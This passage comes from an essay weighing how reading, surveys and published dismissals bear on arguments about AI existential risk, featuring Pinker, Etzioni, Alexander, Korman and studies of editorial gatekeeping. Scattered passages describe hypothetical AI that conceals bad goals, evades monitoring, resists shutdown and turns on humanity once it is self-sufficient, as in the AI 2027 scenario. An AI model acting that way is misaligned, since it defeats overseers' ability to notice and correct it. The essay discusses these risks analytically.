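*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' views on arrival and on leaving. The survey asked for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continue largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

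Scores rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two scores fell and none rose.

An audience that starts at 50 percent contains few people like Martin. There was no comparison group, the second survey came at the end of the event, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. The paper treats the audience's greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but skilled salesmanship also makes people more confident.

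The experiment also found that people who already knew a great deal about the argument arrived no more worried than newcomers. If hearing the case permanently raised people's estimates by 12 points, those who had heard it before would be expected to arrive with higher ones. The effect may fade, or they may have since heard the replies. They may also have differed from the newcomers in other ways, since everyone there had chosen to come.

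Experiments with comparison groups find modest effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, while a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

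In 2024 Nathan Young and a colleague at AI Impacts tested whether short arguments change people's estimates of AI existential risk, using an informal poll that they describe as small and scrappy. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that each person estimated the risk, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. About 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large between the two groups would still occur about 7 percent of the time.

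An earlier round of the poll printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people's answers went down, 7 went up and 12 stayed the same. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that reading the counterarguments may matter as much as reading the arguments.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling reason to think that AI threatens humanity. One participant rated a real argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut his estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero.

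Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reported a much larger effect among 100 people, 20 of whom were friends and family. After about three minutes with one of four short texts, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement on the issue, concludes that public opinion is highly tractable. But he asked people only afterwards whether the text had affected them, and offered three answers that meant "more concerned" and one that meant "less". The AI Impacts poll, which compared estimates before and after, found that only one person in five raised their estimate.

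None of these four studies reports following up with participants weeks later, so the effects could have worn off within days. No participants were asked to read a whole book.

### What a changed mind can show

Ruth's brother could say that the eleven sceptics didn't change their minds because they were stubborn, and Martin could say it was because the argument is weak. They may also have known most of the argument beforehand, since they had spent four months in the tournament. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her mind when she hears it again, however good it is.

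The collaboration's results don't show which of these explanations is right. The sceptics' interest in what their peers would think could reflect stubbornness or a reasonable respect for other people's judgment. Their distrust of long theoretical arguments might be a sound lesson from years of forecasting or a habit that fails when something new happens. The concerned participants also hardly changed their views in response to the sceptics' arguments, so if failing to persuade proves that an argument is weak, both sides' arguments were weak.

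Changed minds are no better evidence of whether an argument is sound. Velikovsky's misleading arguments, for example, completely convinced Alexander. The newcomers at Harvard may have heard a sound argument for the first time, or a misleading one they didn't know enough to resist, and their survey answers would be the same in both cases.

These experiments also cannot show how often sound and unsound arguments convince people, because nobody knows whether the argument for existential risk is sound. Nadia needed both figures for her calculation. To learn whether reading leads people to the truth, researchers have to use topics where they already know the answer.

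### When fact-checkers stop reading

For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates decide which unfamiliar websites to trust. One task used two articles about bullying in schools. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American pediatricians. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away over adoption by same-sex couples.

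All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Only half of the historians did, and more than half of the students preferred the breakaway group's site.

The historians and students mostly stayed on the page they were judging. They read the article, looked at the logo and the references, and noticed whether the web address ended in ".org". The fact-checkers glanced at the page and then opened new tabs to see what other people said about the organisation behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time. Historians are trained to read closely, but close reading is a poor defence against a page designed to look respectable.

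The study had only 45 participants, too few to measure the size of the difference precisely. The fact-checkers were also professionals, so the results don't show that leaving a page early would help everyone.

For Ruth, lateral reading would mean putting the book down after the introduction and looking up its authors and critics. She would quickly learn that Russell is a leading computer scientist and that Yudkowsky has campaigned on the subject for years. That would be enough to stop her from treating Russell as a crank, but it wouldn't tell her whether people could correct a superintelligence. The question in the bullying task was whom to trust, and the people she might trust on AI disagree with each other.

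### When searching makes things worse

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, reports five experiments. In the first, about 3,000 Americans judged news articles published within the previous two days. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. That group was about 19 percent more likely than the others to call an article true when professional fact-checkers judged it false.

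In another experiment, people judged whether an article was true, searched for information about it, and then judged it again. About 18 percent of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true, while only about 6 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

The researchers recorded some participants' searches to find out why. The harm was concentrated among people whose search engines returned unreliable sites. People who pasted in the article's headline or web address were especially likely to get these sites, because pages that repeat a false story's exact words are often spreading it. The articles were also so new that fact-checkers might not have covered them yet.

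This is consistent with Wineburg and McGrew, because their fact-checkers knew which search results to ignore, while Aslett's participants were ordinary members of the public. But it means that telling people to look something up is incomplete advice.

How far the result applies to the AI books is uncertain. They have been out long enough to attract careful critics, and their central claim is a prediction, which fact-checkers cannot mark true or false. Still, if Ruth searches for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she may get a page of results from its publisher, authors and admirers. She would do better to search for the step she doubts, such as whether people could switch off a superintelligence, and to open at least one result by someone who thinks they could.

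## Published dismissals compared with the texts

If Ruth looks for people who think the danger is imaginary, she will soon find famous ones. Martin has no objections of his own and would happily borrow theirs. Published dismissals are easier to judge than his because anyone can compare them with the books. The critic should state the argument as its defenders do, and the objection should address a premise the argument needs, such as the claim that people couldn't correct a superintelligence. Meeting both conditions doesn't make an objection correct, and a critic who meets neither may still be right that nothing terrible will happen.

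How much a critic has read is a separate matter, and usually only the critic knows. Someone can quote a book accurately and still get its argument wrong.

### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote an article for MIT Technology Review titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for alarming news coverage, and complained that its main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions. He then surveyed AI researchers himself, asking them only when people would achieve superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and about a quarter didn't expect it at all.

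He didn't ask anyone whether superintelligence would be dangerous. To get from dates to danger, he had to reason roughly like this:

1. Most AI researchers think superintelligence is more than 25 years away.
2. Anything that far away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. People who think something is beyond the foreseeable horizon don't think it is a threat.

Therefore, most AI researchers don't think superintelligence is a threat to humanity.

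Stuart Russell answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years", which by Etzioni's reasoning meant he saw no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, corrected this in a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that people worry about climate change although its worst effects may be more than 25 years away.

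They also quote Bostrom's statement that an imminent breakthrough is "no part of the argument in this book". Bostrom even thought the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late arrival dates. So Etzioni attacked a claim Bostrom hadn't made, and none of the four premises of the argument mentions a date.

Arrival dates could still matter to Bostrom's advice that people start work on the problem well in advance. A critic might object that work done decades early will be wasted because nobody knows what the machines will be like. That would be a serious objection, but the critic would need evidence that early research is useless, and a survey of arrival dates doesn't provide it.

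AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the date for machines that outdo people at every task. In 2016, Etzioni would have called that date unforeseeable because it was 26 years away, beyond his 25-year horizon. It is now sixteen years away, well within that horizon.

Dafoe and Russell say that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, asked researchers about danger. He surveyed the hundred most cited people in the field. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This shows that many experts were worried, but the combined figure doesn't show how many feared extinction, because it would include a researcher who expected mass unemployment and nothing worse.

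Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compare this to telling engineers who study nuclear meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. Bostrom does expect enormous benefits if people manage to keep control of AI.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. He left their other differences for time to settle, and didn't explain how Russell could give the answer he gave and still be worried.

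The exchange doesn't show how much of *Superintelligence* Etzioni had read. He knew enough about the book to criticise its data, but someone who had read only the sentence about imminence could have avoided his mistake.

### What Pinker wrote before 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has been a prominent sceptic of AI existential risk for longer than almost anyone else. His objections can be good even though he is writing outside his field, which some people would call epistemic trespassing. He first set them out at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress.

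Pinker argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans often want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, but a machine could be brilliant without wanting to dominate anyone. Pinker offers this as a reply to people like Bostrom, but Bostrom agrees with it, and it is close to his own orthogonality thesis. Bostrom worries because of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a machine to want power for its own sake. Pinker's argument does answer stories about power-hungry robots, but none of the three books depends on those stories.

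Pinker also argued that the stories refute themselves. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine must be clever enough to take over the world but stupid enough to misunderstand what people asked for.

The remark about the machine's stupidity misstates the argument. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the machine may understand that its makers meant something else. It carries on because the goal they gave it does not include doing what they meant. The remark about people's foolishness is a better objection. If engineers always test dangerous systems properly and keep control of them until they are safe, the fourth premise is doubtful.

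To support this confidence in engineers, Pinker quoted in *Enlightenment Now* Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. But in their reply to Etzioni, Russell and Dafoe had written that Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, stated in 1960 the problem of giving machines the right objectives, and that nobody had solved it yet.

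The writer Phil Torres accused Pinker in 2019 of quoting people in ways that didn't represent their views. Torres had contacted some of them. The biologist Jerry Coyne defended Pinker in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Coyne thought the passages on AI only showed a difference of opinion, and that Torres had no substantive criticism of Pinker's data on health and morals. Coyne may be right about the data, but a reader who knew Russell only from *Enlightenment Now* would be surprised to learn that he was worried about AI.

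Pinker also objected that fear of AI diverts resources from other problems, that past predictions of doom had failed, and that constant alarming stories harm morale. None of these objections concerns the premises. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, answers that the objection about resources begs the question, because whether people should spend money on AI risk depends on whether the risk is serious. Freitas-Groff adds that a careful case for worry can allow for AI's benefits and treat catastrophe as improbable. Someone who accepted that case would want at least modest spending on the problem.

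By 2023 Pinker was also disputing the first premise. When an interviewer for Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* (2023) asked about artificial general intelligence, he called the idea "incoherent", like the idea of a "general machine". He said that being able to imagine Superman's powers doesn't make them physically possible. This is a reasonable objection to a machine that could solve any problem. The books' arguments require only a machine that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and the idea of outperforming someone at a long list of tasks is coherent.

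Several of Steven Pinker's critics think he doesn't know the argument. A post about an earlier dispute, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, drew comments from people who love his books and were sad to see him argue for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. One guessed that he might not have read about it, but he could have read about it and concluded that it restated the old fear of domination. The comments mention a podcast debate with Russell, so he had at least had the chance to hear the argument from someone who believes it.

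### The exchange with Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his views against someone who would push back. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira, who runs the podcast *Doom Debates*, says the proposed stakes were $5,000 against $1,000.

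Pinker declined six days later. His *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) calls formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He says they reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience, and that bets should be about predictions people can check. He denies calling Alexander names but stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

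It was reasonable for Pinker to refuse to debate. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth answer on stage may show only that the speaker has practised, and Alexander later agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth. Pinker put his arguments in writing, so declining to debate didn't mean he was refusing to consider the other side.

Criticizing the paperclip example, however, does little to refute Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on it. He uses the example to show what could follow from an arbitrary goal. According to a Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. According to the summary, the example also assumes a machine that pursues one goal to the exclusion of everything else. This second point matters more because it bears on the third premise. Thorstad makes it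 more carefully with his example of the bank he wouldn't rob.

According to the summary, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He says he takes the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and he recommends careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

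These concessions weaken his older arguments. If language models can do much more than he expected, he has less reason to trust his sense of what machines will never do. If companies are reckless, he can't assume that nobody would be foolish enough to hand control to an untested machine. He could still think extinction extremely unlikely, but he would need other reasons.

Alexander replied with his own open letter. He began with Pinker's first argument, that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to AI and ends in "perfect omniscience". Pinker himself thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

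Pinker's word "omniscience" is unfair, since a machine could outdo people at nearly everything and still not know a great deal. The rest of his argument is relevant. If intelligence isn't one thing, improving some skills may not improve the others. And if a machine has to do slow experiments to learn what it needs, people have more time to notice what it is doing.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that he needs nothing more philosophical. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists have found a similar common factor in rats, primates and birds.

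He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that used Pinker's kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, but the paper argues that "bigger" has no clear meaning because a snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but little in it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It does less to show that AI will end up far smarter than people. Alexander says there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level, such as just below the human one. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above the human level. Benchmark scores also don't show how much a machine could work out without experiments, so they don't answer that part of Pinker's argument.

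Alexander is more successful in criticizing Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022 the two argued at length about GPT-3 with Gary Marcus and others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also took part, recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the system's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, such systems couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would be able to do this, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do it easily.

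But Alexander slightly overstates Pinker's position as well. He says Pinker seemed at each stage to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent. In the 2023 quotation he gives, Pinker says only "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and something can improve a great deal without improving exponentially.

In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen called a Scott Alexander post about Cowen's views on AI "a gross misrepresentation". Cowen said that it ignored his main points, including that AI development is happening anyway and that the United States has to think about China. Cowen was judging an attack on himself, so his word doesn't settle the matter. If he is right, though, Alexander made the mistake even though he had presumably read what he was criticising.

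### Pinker's long answer

On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with a passage from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the passage, an AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

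It is fair to hold Alexander to a story he helped write. But a person could find the spray and the drones ridiculous and still accept the books' argument, which requires only that a superintelligence would have some way to win. Each extra detail makes a story less likely without weakening that argument. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that cavalrymen in 1825 couldn't have guessed which weapons a modern army would use against them.

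Pinker is also careless about the date. He remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away and is the authors' "modal (most likely) year". In the passage he has just quoted, people die in 2030, and 2027 is presumably the most likely year for the advances in AI that lead to their deaths. A hurried reader would conclude that the forecast is for everyone to die in 2027. Pinker does mention that the authors' median dates were later.

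Pinker cites Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, one in five and one in three, and links to the posts they come from. Hollis Robbins read both men's pieces and wrote a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). According to her, Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". Hinton might partly agree, since he has called his own estimate a guess. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is negligible, and Pinker makes an estimate too when he calls the scenarios preposterous.

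The most useful disagreement Robbins describes is about chips and electricity. Pinker thinks people are safe partly because AI depends on machines that humans build and run, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. Alexander thinks people will hand those jobs over to AI. Pinker understands the argument here and disputes its fourth premise.

The passage from *AI 2027* contains a possible answer to Pinker's objection. The AI in the story behaves well until it has built its own factories and power supply, and kills people only after that. If things went that way, an AI's dependence on people would give them time but not lasting safety, and the time would help only if they noticed that something was wrong. Martin could borrow Pinker's objection, but he would need an opinion on whether people would notice.

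Little of the dispute between Alexander and Pinker depends on who has read what. Alexander told Pinker that his public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and attacked his reasoning and predictions. Pinker spent weeks on an answer that takes most of an hour to read, so he can't be accused of ignoring what Alexander wrote, though he may be wrong about the risk. Robbins, speaking as Rand, complains that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that readers will hardly know what they are arguing about.

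### The reception of the 2025 book

Singal notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that reading it convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger. Mowshowitz shares the book's concerns and is pleased, but Casar's change of mind is no better evidence for the book's argument than the Harvard audience's.

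Most reviewers who read the book but didn't accept its conclusion said which steps didn't convince them. The Argument's reviewer objected to the barely defended assumption about long-term goals, and Kraus pointed to three open questions, including how hard alignment is. Both objections concern steps that the book's argument needs.

These objections are much stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty than against the milder claims of Bostrom and Russell. If nobody knows how hard alignment is, Yudkowsky and Soares can't be sure that everyone will die. But alignment might be very hard, and that possibility is enough to make the risk serious. Anyone who learned from Kraus's review that the case was unproven and concluded that there was nothing to worry about would have misunderstood the review.

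A non-reader could also hardly have made The Argument's objection on her own. Someone has to look for a book's defence of an assumption before saying that it is missing. A summary isn't enough, because the summariser may have cut the defence to save space. Non-readers can dispute a book's claims, but they have to rely on someone else to know what it leaves out.

Unusually, Williams admits that he judged the book by its title before reading it. He took the title for hyperbole, but the authors meant it literally. His verdict was shrewder as a guess that their claim went further than their evidence, since the reviewers who read the book made much the same complaint. Williams could tell from the title that the thesis was extreme, but not whether the premises could support a weaker one.

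One can rarely be this definite about anyone else. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch that slowed the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, has posted that the idea of artificial superintelligence is stupid and that he doesn't believe it is even physically possible. In *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F\*\*king Stupid”*, Shapira describes their quarrel, in which Hutchins attributed to him a line he says he never wrote, refused to come on his podcast and blocked him.

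Shapira tells the story as an opponent, and nothing in it shows what Hutchins has or hasn't read. Hutchins's claim about physics contradicts the first premise, so it is at least relevant. But the authors argue that no law of physics prevents silicon from matching a brain, and a flat denial doesn't answer that argument. Hutchins's discovery of a kill switch in one piece of malware is impressive, but it doesn't make him an expert on what computers can ever do.

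### A reader who changed his mind about Bostrom

Zack Korman, another security expert, did agree to debate Shapira. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira reports that Korman was already reading Bostrom at Oxford and worrying about AI doom in 2016. Korman has since changed his mind and thinks the focus on extinction is itself dangerous.

Korman's main objection is that people will get plenty of warnings. He expects AI systems to cause serious harm well before they can kill everyone, and says "then we get an opportunity to stop things." Shapira asked him to imagine a billion minds working at ten times human speed, and Korman still expected humanity to win.

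Korman's claim that faults will appear early and one at a time contradicts an essential claim in the books. When Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe, they assume that some faults will appear too late to fix. If Korman is right, engineers can correct the faults as they do in other technologies, and a person could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about everything else and still be fairly optimistic.

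Shapira replied that he couldn't see anybody at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman suggested that another company might notice the trouble and tell OpenAI, and that if OpenAI couldn't stop its system, the president could bomb the data centre. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both of them. Another company did notice and tell OpenAI, much as Korman imagines, but OpenAI hadn't noticed on its own, and the agents were nowhere near capable enough to threaten everyone.

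Korman also says history is full of stories about how things could have gone badly and never did. Any species looking back on its history could say this, because only surviving species can look back. His stronger point is that failures usually vary in size, with small ones more common than large ones.

Russell's answer about the off switch applies here too. If a capable system hid its bad goals, the small failures would stop when people most needed them as warnings. So the dispute is about whether early systems will be competent enough to cause trouble but not to conceal it. A book can explain why that matters, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as engineers' studies of how systems behave when they seem not to detect monitoring.

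### Explaining the fear instead of answering it

Other critics have focused on why people believe in the danger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) takes an outside view, as Cegłowski does in his talk. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as things that people expected to destroy civilization, and notes that civilization is still here. It also grants that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves separate evaluation, so it isn't quite a dismissal of the books.

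The list is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks. The mass starvation that people expected from overpopulation hasn't happened. But we don't know whether a full-scale nuclear war would kill everyone, because there hasn't been one. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet either, so Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction can't have failed already.

Palladium also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the 1770s or the 1860s, although some Victorian intellectuals worried about running out of coal. It takes this as a sign that something about modern Western culture may be responsible for the later fear. The fear may instead have begun when machines became powerful enough to be frightening.

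Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, calls the existential danger "a made-up risk" in an interview published by Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He says people believe in it mainly because of films and other science fiction. He doesn't rule it out completely, but he considers it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe out humanity.

Films may well explain why many people find the idea easy to imagine, but they don't explain why Wiener worried about machines with the wrong objectives, or why Bostrom's agent would keep checking its 32 paperclips. Kaplan also can't appeal to the limits of current technology, because according to Mounk, Kaplan has at times argued that artificial general intelligence may already exist. His disagreement with the books must therefore concern the later premises, about goals and control. The comparison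 with aliens doesn't help with those, and it is obviously weak because nobody is spending billions of dollars to bring aliens here, as they are to develop AI.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* mentions *Superintelligence* and the 2025 book, and points out that Coxon's warning contained nothing new. According to the essay, the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing." It says the AI industry has spent years encouraging the public to see its products as the work of geniuses beyond ordinary understanding, so people were ready to believe the products could kill them.

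That may explain why a resignation caused a panic even though books on the same theme had been on sale for over a decade. It fits the books less well, since Bostrom and Russell were university academics and Yudkowsky and Soares worked for a nonprofit. And whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off doesn't depend on how journalists frame the question.

An explanation of why people believe something can sometimes be a reason to doubt it. If the video would have frightened Ruth's brother whether or not the danger was real, his fear is not evidence of danger. But this removes only one reason for belief and doesn't affect the authors' arguments. Similarly, a critic could say that sceptics dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film or because the thought of it is unbearable, and be right about many of them without having shown that there is any danger.

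### Whether readers make better objections

These cases are too few and too hand-picked to show whether people who read the books usually make more accurate objections. Of these critics, only Williams is known to have judged a book before reading it. People who read the books may also be more careful to begin with, which would make their objections better even if they learned nothing from the books.

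Kraus, Korman and The Argument's reviewer could each say which step they doubted, and Korman doubted one that the authors regard as crucial. A critic can also find that step in a decent summary, but the cases suggest that she is more likely to find the authors' answer to her objection if she reads the book. Several of the weaker dismissals repeat an objection as if nobody had answered it. For example, Pinker told people who fear AI that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate, which Bostrom had been saying since 2012.

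If Martin wants to give up his podcast for something better, Korman's point about warnings is probably his best option. Before he tries it on Ruth's brother, he should read what Russell says about machines that hide their intentions, which takes up a few pages of one book. He could ask Ruth's brother to read Korman in exchange.

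## Arguments rejected unread in science and publishing

Nobody can check yet whether Pinker and Korman are right, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But editors and scientists reject a great deal of work without reading it properly, and in many cases people can now check whether they were right to.

### What journal editors miss

Editors at leading journals reject most submissions before any outside expert sees them, a practice they call desk rejection. According to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals*, editors at *Science* reject about 80 percent of submissions this way. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, which criticises the practice, describes a single editor deciding quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief inspection. Ruth has seen about as much of the 2025 book, though the editor knows the field.

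Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) reports that the journals rejected 946 of the manuscripts and that at least one of the three desk-rejected 722. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected papers, so Siler and his colleagues could count how often they were cited.

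On average, the editors chose well. Papers they rejected without outside review went on to get fewer citations than papers rejected after review, and rejected papers got fewer than accepted ones. But the three journals had rejected the fourteen most cited papers, twelve of them without outside review.

That sounds worse than it is, because the journals turned down nearly everything. If they had filled their 62 places at random from the papers that were eventually published somewhere, they would have missed all fourteen about a third of the time. And since 72 percent of the manuscripts were desk-rejected at least once, a random fourteen would include about ten that were. So the editors could recognise weak papers, but there is no sign that they could recognise the most influential ones. Few of the desk-rejected manuscripts became that influential, though. Only 12 of the 722, under 2 percent,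 ended up among the fourteen.

Ecology editors seem to do better. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, contacted authors about 10,580 published papers and asked which journals had earlier rejected each one. Papers that ended up among the most cited tenth in their journal were only 23 percent as likely as ordinary papers to have been desk-rejected. Of the rejected papers that moved to a less prominent journal, 3.8 percent collected more citations than the typical paper in the journal that had rejected them. However, only a quarter of the authors replied, and abandoned papers weren't in the sample. Paine and Fox both edit journals they studied.

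A looser filter may let through more exceptional work as well as more poor work. The Scientist's *PNAS review policy by numbers* describes a comparison of more than 2,600 papers in a journal that used to let members of the US National Academy of Sciences submit work by an easier route. The members' papers got fewer citations on average than papers that went through standard review, but the top tenth of the members' papers got more than the top tenth of the others. If the AI books are right, their argument is an extreme case, and a filter that works well on ordinary books could still fail on it.

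### Why citations are a rough measure

A citation shows that another researcher mentioned a paper, not that the paper is true. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, and more than a thousand later papers cite it, mostly to criticise it. Papers about a widely used laboratory method can also be cited far more often than papers with a more important result.

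Editors sometimes have aims other than picking the most cited papers. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) explains that the *British Medical Journal*, where she was executive editor, looks for work that could affect how doctors treat patients and interest a broad readership, so an excellent laboratory study might belong elsewhere. She also separates two jobs that people often confuse. Specialists check whether the authors did the work properly, while editors decide whether their readers will want it. A desk rejection is usually a decision about readers' interest, so it is more like Ruth leaving a book on the table than like Martin calling its argument nonsense.

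Rejection itself can also change how many citations a paper gets. A paper in a famous journal gets more attention, which makes the editors look wiser than they were. But authors may improve a paper after a rejection, which makes the editors look more foolish. *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017) largely avoids this problem by comparing two groups of rejected papers, drawn from 30,000 submissions to four economics journals. Papers that the editors rejected after consulting referees got roughly 80 percent more citations than papers rejected at the desk. Neither group benefited from appearing in the journal, so the editors must have learned something real from their quick look.

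Editors might judge a paper's quality from its authors' names. *Science* and *Science Advances* accepted 11.6 percent of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4 percent from the least prestigious. The researchers who counted them don't know how much of the gap comes from the quality of the papers and how much from the reputation of the institutions. But the economics editors Card and DellaVigna studied seem to have favored authors with few publications. The papers they desk-rejected from authors with long publication records usually got more citations than the papers they sent to referees from little-published authors.

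### Aaronson's ten signs

Mathematics is a better test than medicine because mathematicians can eventually settle whether a proof works. In January 2008 several people asked Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who argued with Pinker about GPT-3, for his opinion of a paper that claimed to solve a famous problem about comparing networks. He replied that he would have no time for anything else if he read all such papers. Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, then set out how he decides in ten minutes whether to read one:

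1. The authors didn't use TeX, the standard program for typesetting mathematics.
2. They don't understand the question.
3. Their method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false, and they don't discuss this.
4. Their method conflicts with a known proof that such a thing is impossible.
5. They start by claiming a proof and end by saying that it seems to work.
6. They plunge into technicalities without a new idea.
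7. They don't build on anyone's earlier work.
8. They spend pages on material that every expert knows.
9. They dwell on the practical or philosophical importance of the result.
10. Their techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Aaronson considers the last sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one. He imagines a friend in Boston who blindfolds him, drives him around for twenty minutes and announces that they are in Beijing. He can see writing in Chinese and pagoda roofs, and he can't immediately prove his friend wrong. But they never crossed an ocean, so they are probably in Chinatown.

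Three people who wrote in to Aaronson's blog had thought the 2008 paper looked good, but its author withdrew his claim. Aaronson later linked to an argument that the paper's approach, if it had worked, would also have solved a much harder problem, which is the third sign.

Aaronson has also bet money on his judgment. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, announced a solution to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Settling it carries a million-dollar prize. Before anyone had found a fatal flaw, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own if Deolalikar won. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) recounts that other experts went through the paper and found fundamental flaws. Fantl would presumably approve of the bet, since Aaronson was confident that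 the proof was wrong before he could say where.

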